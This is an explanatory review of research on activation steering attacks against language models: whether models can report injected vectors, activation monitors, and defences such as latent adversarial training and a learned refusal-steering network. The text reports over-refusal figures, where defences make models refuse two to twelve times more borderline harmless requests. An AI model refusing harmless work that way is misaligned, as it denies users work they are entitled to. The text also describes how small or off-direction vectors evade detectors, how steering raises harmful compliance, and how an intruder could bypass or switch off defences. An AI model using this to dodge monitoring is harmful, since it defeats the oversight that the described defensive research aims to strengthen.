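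Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested which vectors Gemma would miss by computing vectors for the same concepts with other methods and scaling them all to the same length. Gemma detected 64 to 96 per cent of the vectors from methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training vectors, but only 1 to 9 per cent from methods where the similarity was below 0.3. It detected no random directions, which it had been trained to ignore.

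The results therefore don't show that these models can detect tampering in general. A vector that weakens refusals may point in quite a different direction from one for "violin" or "justice". The researchers acknowledge that real attacks may use vectors unlike those in the training data.

### Asking a model without special training

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models, without training them to detect vectors. He told each model that researchers could inject thoughts into its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed one. The vectors represented 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before using the word, and named the right concept. The report had to come first because a model could otherwise infer the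 injection from its own text, for example by noticing that it had written about aquariums for no reason.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Success required naming the injected concept, so this result is most comparable to the best trained model's 71.2 per cent identification rate, not its 95.5 per cent detection rate. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

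Detection failed in several ways. With a vector for "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Some strong vectors dominated the reply or made it incoherent. Random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors to affect the reports at all, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100.

The question also gave the model a large hint. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model said yes in 20 per cent of clean trials and 42 per cent of steered ones. Only 2 of the 50 steered replies suggested that the model had recognised the vector. An operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask the leading question, and the neutral one would raise many false alarms.

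Open models can also detect added vectors to some extent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. The version without chat training reported a vector in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been added. The chat version had no false positives but detected only 10.8 per cent of vectors added at a moderate strength. Experiments on another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, traced the improvement to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

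According to the study, some features in Gemma's later layers push it to answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to an added vector by suppressing these later features. Removing the refusal direction from the model raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this hides some of what they can detect. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that open models contain internal signs of detection, which the final layers suppress.

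### When "yes" is not a detection

An added vector might make a model say "yes" to everything. To check for this, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much a vector changed the score of "Yes" relative to "No":

change = [score(Yes) − score(No)] with the vector − [score(Yes) − score(No)] without it

The study made the same measurement for questions with an obvious negative answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. If the change is equally large for both kinds of question, the vector has only made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The study concludes that this bias undermines yes-or-no tests in small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In a similar check on Opus 4.1, Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the bias doesn't explain his results.

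Asking a small model where a vector was added is a better test than asking a yes-or-no question, because a general tendency to agree doesn't help it choose the right position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives the model ten possible positions in a text, along with the answer "none".

Researchers also disagree about what the successes mean. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept that caused it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection involves any representation of the model's own state, or only sensitivity to irregularities. The disagreement matters for claims about introspection, but much less to an operator, who could use any reliable alarm.

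Detection rates depend on which replies researchers count. The study of content-agnostic introspection calculates its rates from coherent replies only, and it includes settings where as few as 5 per cent of replies were coherent. If half of that 5 per cent reported a vector, the detection rate would be 50 per cent, but an operator would see a report in only 2.5 per cent of trials.

### A monitor inside the model's computation

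A separate monitor avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on the steered model to describe itself. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested monitors made from a small set of extra weights. These weights become active only after the model has answered, so they can use the internal vectors stored during the exchange without affecting the answer.

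To check that such a monitor can find information that exists only in hidden states, they changed the hidden state of Qwen3 14B to

h' = h + sλz

where z is a fixed random vector of length one, λ sets the size of the change, and s is either +1 or −1. They chose the sign at random for each example, so the text held no clue to it. The monitor had to say whether the sign was positive, and it learned to do so.

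Detecting the vector in this test is easier than catching an attacker, because the researchers trained a separate monitor for each size λ, using the same vector z that appeared in the test. Every example also contained a vector, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate on clean inputs.

In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's statistical model, positive and negative changes of size λ are twice as far from each other as either is from a clean state. This larger distance makes it easier to tell the signs apart than to notice a change at all.

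| Shift in the best test's score, in standard deviations | AUC for telling a changed state from a clean one | AUC for telling the two signs apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.92 | Over 0.99 |

These are theoretical values for an observer who knows the vector, not measurements from Qwen3. They show that success at reading the sign of a large change is weak evidence that a monitor would notice a small one.

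In the main experiments by Oldfield and colleagues, the cause of the behaviour was in the text. Monitors had to predict whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer to a moral question. Using the original hidden states, they reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on four models. Monitors trained on hidden states from a replay of the same words in a different format reached 0.95 to 0.97. The original states helped only slightly because most of the information was in the text. An added vector leaves no trace in the prompt, so a monitor that reads a fresh replay from a clean model can't detect the vector directly and has to rely on its effects on the reply.

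An operator who has recorded a suspect system's hidden states could still run its prompts and replies through a trusted copy and subtract one set of states from the other. This comparison could be useful because a model without random components in its layers produces the same hidden states each time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Oldfield and colleagues replayed text to rebuild hidden states for a different purpose, and monitors trained on the rebuilt states did almost as well as those trained on the originals. They matched the software versions, numerical precision and batch size. An operator would also have to trust the recording, run the extra computation and know about any legitimate steering.

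*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) proposes a detector for models that process both images and text. In a clean model, hidden states in neighbouring layers tend to point in similar directions, and an added vector can disturb this pattern. The detector learns the usual pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs whose hidden states depart from it. It needs neither a trusted copy of the model nor examples of attacks.

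### Why small changes can be harder to detect

Such methods can miss small changes to hidden states. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Is Leaking* that five detectors that read those states performed close to chance on some small changes, with AUCs of at most 0.56.

This is consistent with the high detection rates for concept vectors. A concept vector has to be strong enough to introduce a recognisable idea into the model's later computation, and the trained models had seen hundreds of similar vectors. A change made for another purpose may not need to represent any concept, and can be small compared with the normal variation between prompts.

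A toy detector shows how size and direction combine. Suppose that it measures how far a change reaches along one learned direction, and that it raises an alarm above 5. (These numbers are invented.)

| Change to the hidden state | Length | Cosine with the learned direction | Detector's score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| Weaker copy of the same vector | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | No |
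| Equally long vector in an unfamiliar direction | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | No |
| Small change in an unfamiliar direction | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the weaker copy, but it might also flag many clean prompts. No reasonable threshold would catch the last change, so the defender would need a different detector.

A change that escapes detection may also be too weak to make the model answer harmful requests.

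### Why detection is not resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models that can report a steering vector still follow it. They asked five models 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset while steering each model towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
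|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the increase arises because the original models sometimes gave incoherent replies, which don't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the targeted wrong answer instead. An attacker could therefore steer them to that answer more easily, but the original models weren't always correct when they didn't give it.

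The researchers also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests answered before detection training | Harmful requests answered after detection training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Training alone raised the rate from 1 to 23 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap. Steering also had a larger effect after training. At the highest strength, it added 32 points to the trained model's rate and 18 points to the original's. Other studies have found that even light training on unrelated material can weaken refusals, so learning to detect vectors may not be the specific cause. A model trained for equally long on another task would be a useful control.

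Fonseca Rivera and Africa's explanation is that reporting a vector and answering a question use different parts of the computation. The trained model turns the vector into a signal that produces the words of a report, but its training did not teach it to subtract the vector's effect from its other answers.

An operator could act on the alarm, for example by discarding the reply and restarting the model from trusted files. This works only if the vector is present when the operator asks the model about injected thoughts. Code that changes the model's vectors only for a prepared list of requests, like the tampered package that Yuan and colleagues built, would not change them for this question, and the model would correctly answer "no". An attacker who can add one vector might also be able to add another that makes a denial more likely.

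Some models recover from steering without being asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the subject of a question. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the vector was still active. Smaller models did so less often. Instructions and training on examples of self-correction made recovery more common. But the model cannot tell an attack from steering its operator wants, so stronger resistance could interfere with both.

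### Latent adversarial training

To make a model resist an added vector, researchers can train it while such vectors are acting on it. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues used in 2024 to strengthen refusals, does this by alternating between an attack and a correction. In its general form, the objective is

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ; θ) ]

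Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ is a change to the hidden state h, and ε limits the length of δ. The loss L is high when the model complies with a harmful request and low when it refuses. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change.

The training's effect is stored in the weights, so an attacker can't remove it just by changing the server's settings. The protection depends on which perturbations the training covered, so a vector longer than ε, or one added at another layer, may still work.

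### Steering Beyond the Support

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small separate network that steers hidden states back towards refusal when they look like the result of an attack. The "support" is the range of examples a defence has seen in training. Earlier defences often failed outside that range. For example, Chen and colleagues trained an existing method called AlphaSteer on one kind of text attack against Mistral 7B. Attacks of that kind then had an average harmfulness score of 8.8 out of 100, but five unfamiliar kinds averaged 32.3.

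Their network assigns a number f(h) to each hidden state, and they train it to give higher numbers to states that lead to refusal. While the model runs, the defence repeats the step

h ← h + η∇f(h)

where ∇f(h) is the direction in which f rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this push depends on the hidden state, and it should be close to zero for harmless requests.

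Training needs examples of attacked states, which the researchers simulate instead of collecting real attacks. They start from the hidden state h_r of a harmful request that the model refuses, and add a vector v of length one, multiplied by a fixed size R:

h_adv = h_r + Rv

Training then alternates between two goals. With f fixed, it looks for a set V of such vectors that maximises

−E‖∇f(h_adv)‖² + γD(V)

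where E means the average. The first term favours attacked states where f is nearly flat, so that the defence hardly pushes them. D(V) favours vectors that have consistent effects on later layers and differ from one another, and γ sets its weight. With V fixed, training adjusts f to minimise

L_g + λ₁E‖∇f(h_b)‖² − λ₂E‖∇f(h_adv)‖²

L_g raises f for refusals relative to all other states and discourages slopes steeper than 1. The second term flattens f around the hidden states h_b of harmless requests, and the third steepens it around attacked ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

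Suppose a hidden state is a single number, with harmless requests near 0 and refusals near 10. If f is flat up to 3 and then rises with a slope of 1 until 10, steps of size 1 will move an attacked state from 6 to 10 and leave a harmless one at 0. But an attacked state at 2.5 also stays where it is. The search for V targets such gaps, and the next round of training is meant to close them without disturbing the harmless states nearby.

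In the simulated attacks, an average of 148 of the 512 vectors found for Llama 3 8B made it comply with a given harmful request, compared with 185 of 512 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 267 of 512 for Mistral 7B. The vectors had average cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.11 with one another, so a defence that monitors a single direction would miss many of them.

### Gains and needless refusals

Chen and colleagues tested the finished defence on six kinds of text attack, using harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score out of 100, where higher means more harmful. The figure in brackets is the share of borderline but harmless requests that each model refused.

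| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93 (7.4%) | 59.72 (1.7%) | 33.27 (4.6%) |
| Circuit breaking | 3.85 (49.0%) | 5.42 (83.3%) | 5.70 (35.5%) |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.05 (38.4%) | 6.70 (32.3%) | 5.82 (28.3%) |
| Steering Beyond the Support | 4.01 (16.6%) | 5.26 (20.7%) | 4.46 (23.3%) |

The new defence was about as safe as circuit breaking and slightly safer than latent adversarial training, with fewer needless refusals than either. But it still made the models refuse two to twelve times as many borderline requests as they did without a defence. Some of its training examples came from OR-Bench, which was also the source of the refusal test, and this may have improved its results on that test.

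It lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores by at most 1.6 percentage points on three tests of science, truthfulness and mathematics. Qwen lost up to 4 points, with the largest drop in mathematics. Latent adversarial training lowered Qwen's scores by up to 5.3 points.

The researchers describe the scores under attack as mostly below 5 per cent, which is true of 10 of the 18 combinations of model and attack. On Mistral, they also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. For one kind of text attack, the score was 63.3 without a defence and 7.1 with it. The score rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised the text against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker could also read f.

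All of these attackers could change only the prompt. The defence was trained with added vectors, but the main tests didn't measure whether it stops an attacker who adds a vector to the finished system's hidden states. Its success against text attacks is weak evidence that it would, since circuit breaking also resists those attacks well but did not stop Schwinn and colleagues' attack on input embeddings.

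How well a defence works also depends on the attacker's access. Someone who shares a malicious vector does not control the victim's other software, so a defence that acts after the vector is added might correct its effect. An intruder who controls the server could add the vector after the defence has acted, or switch the defence off.
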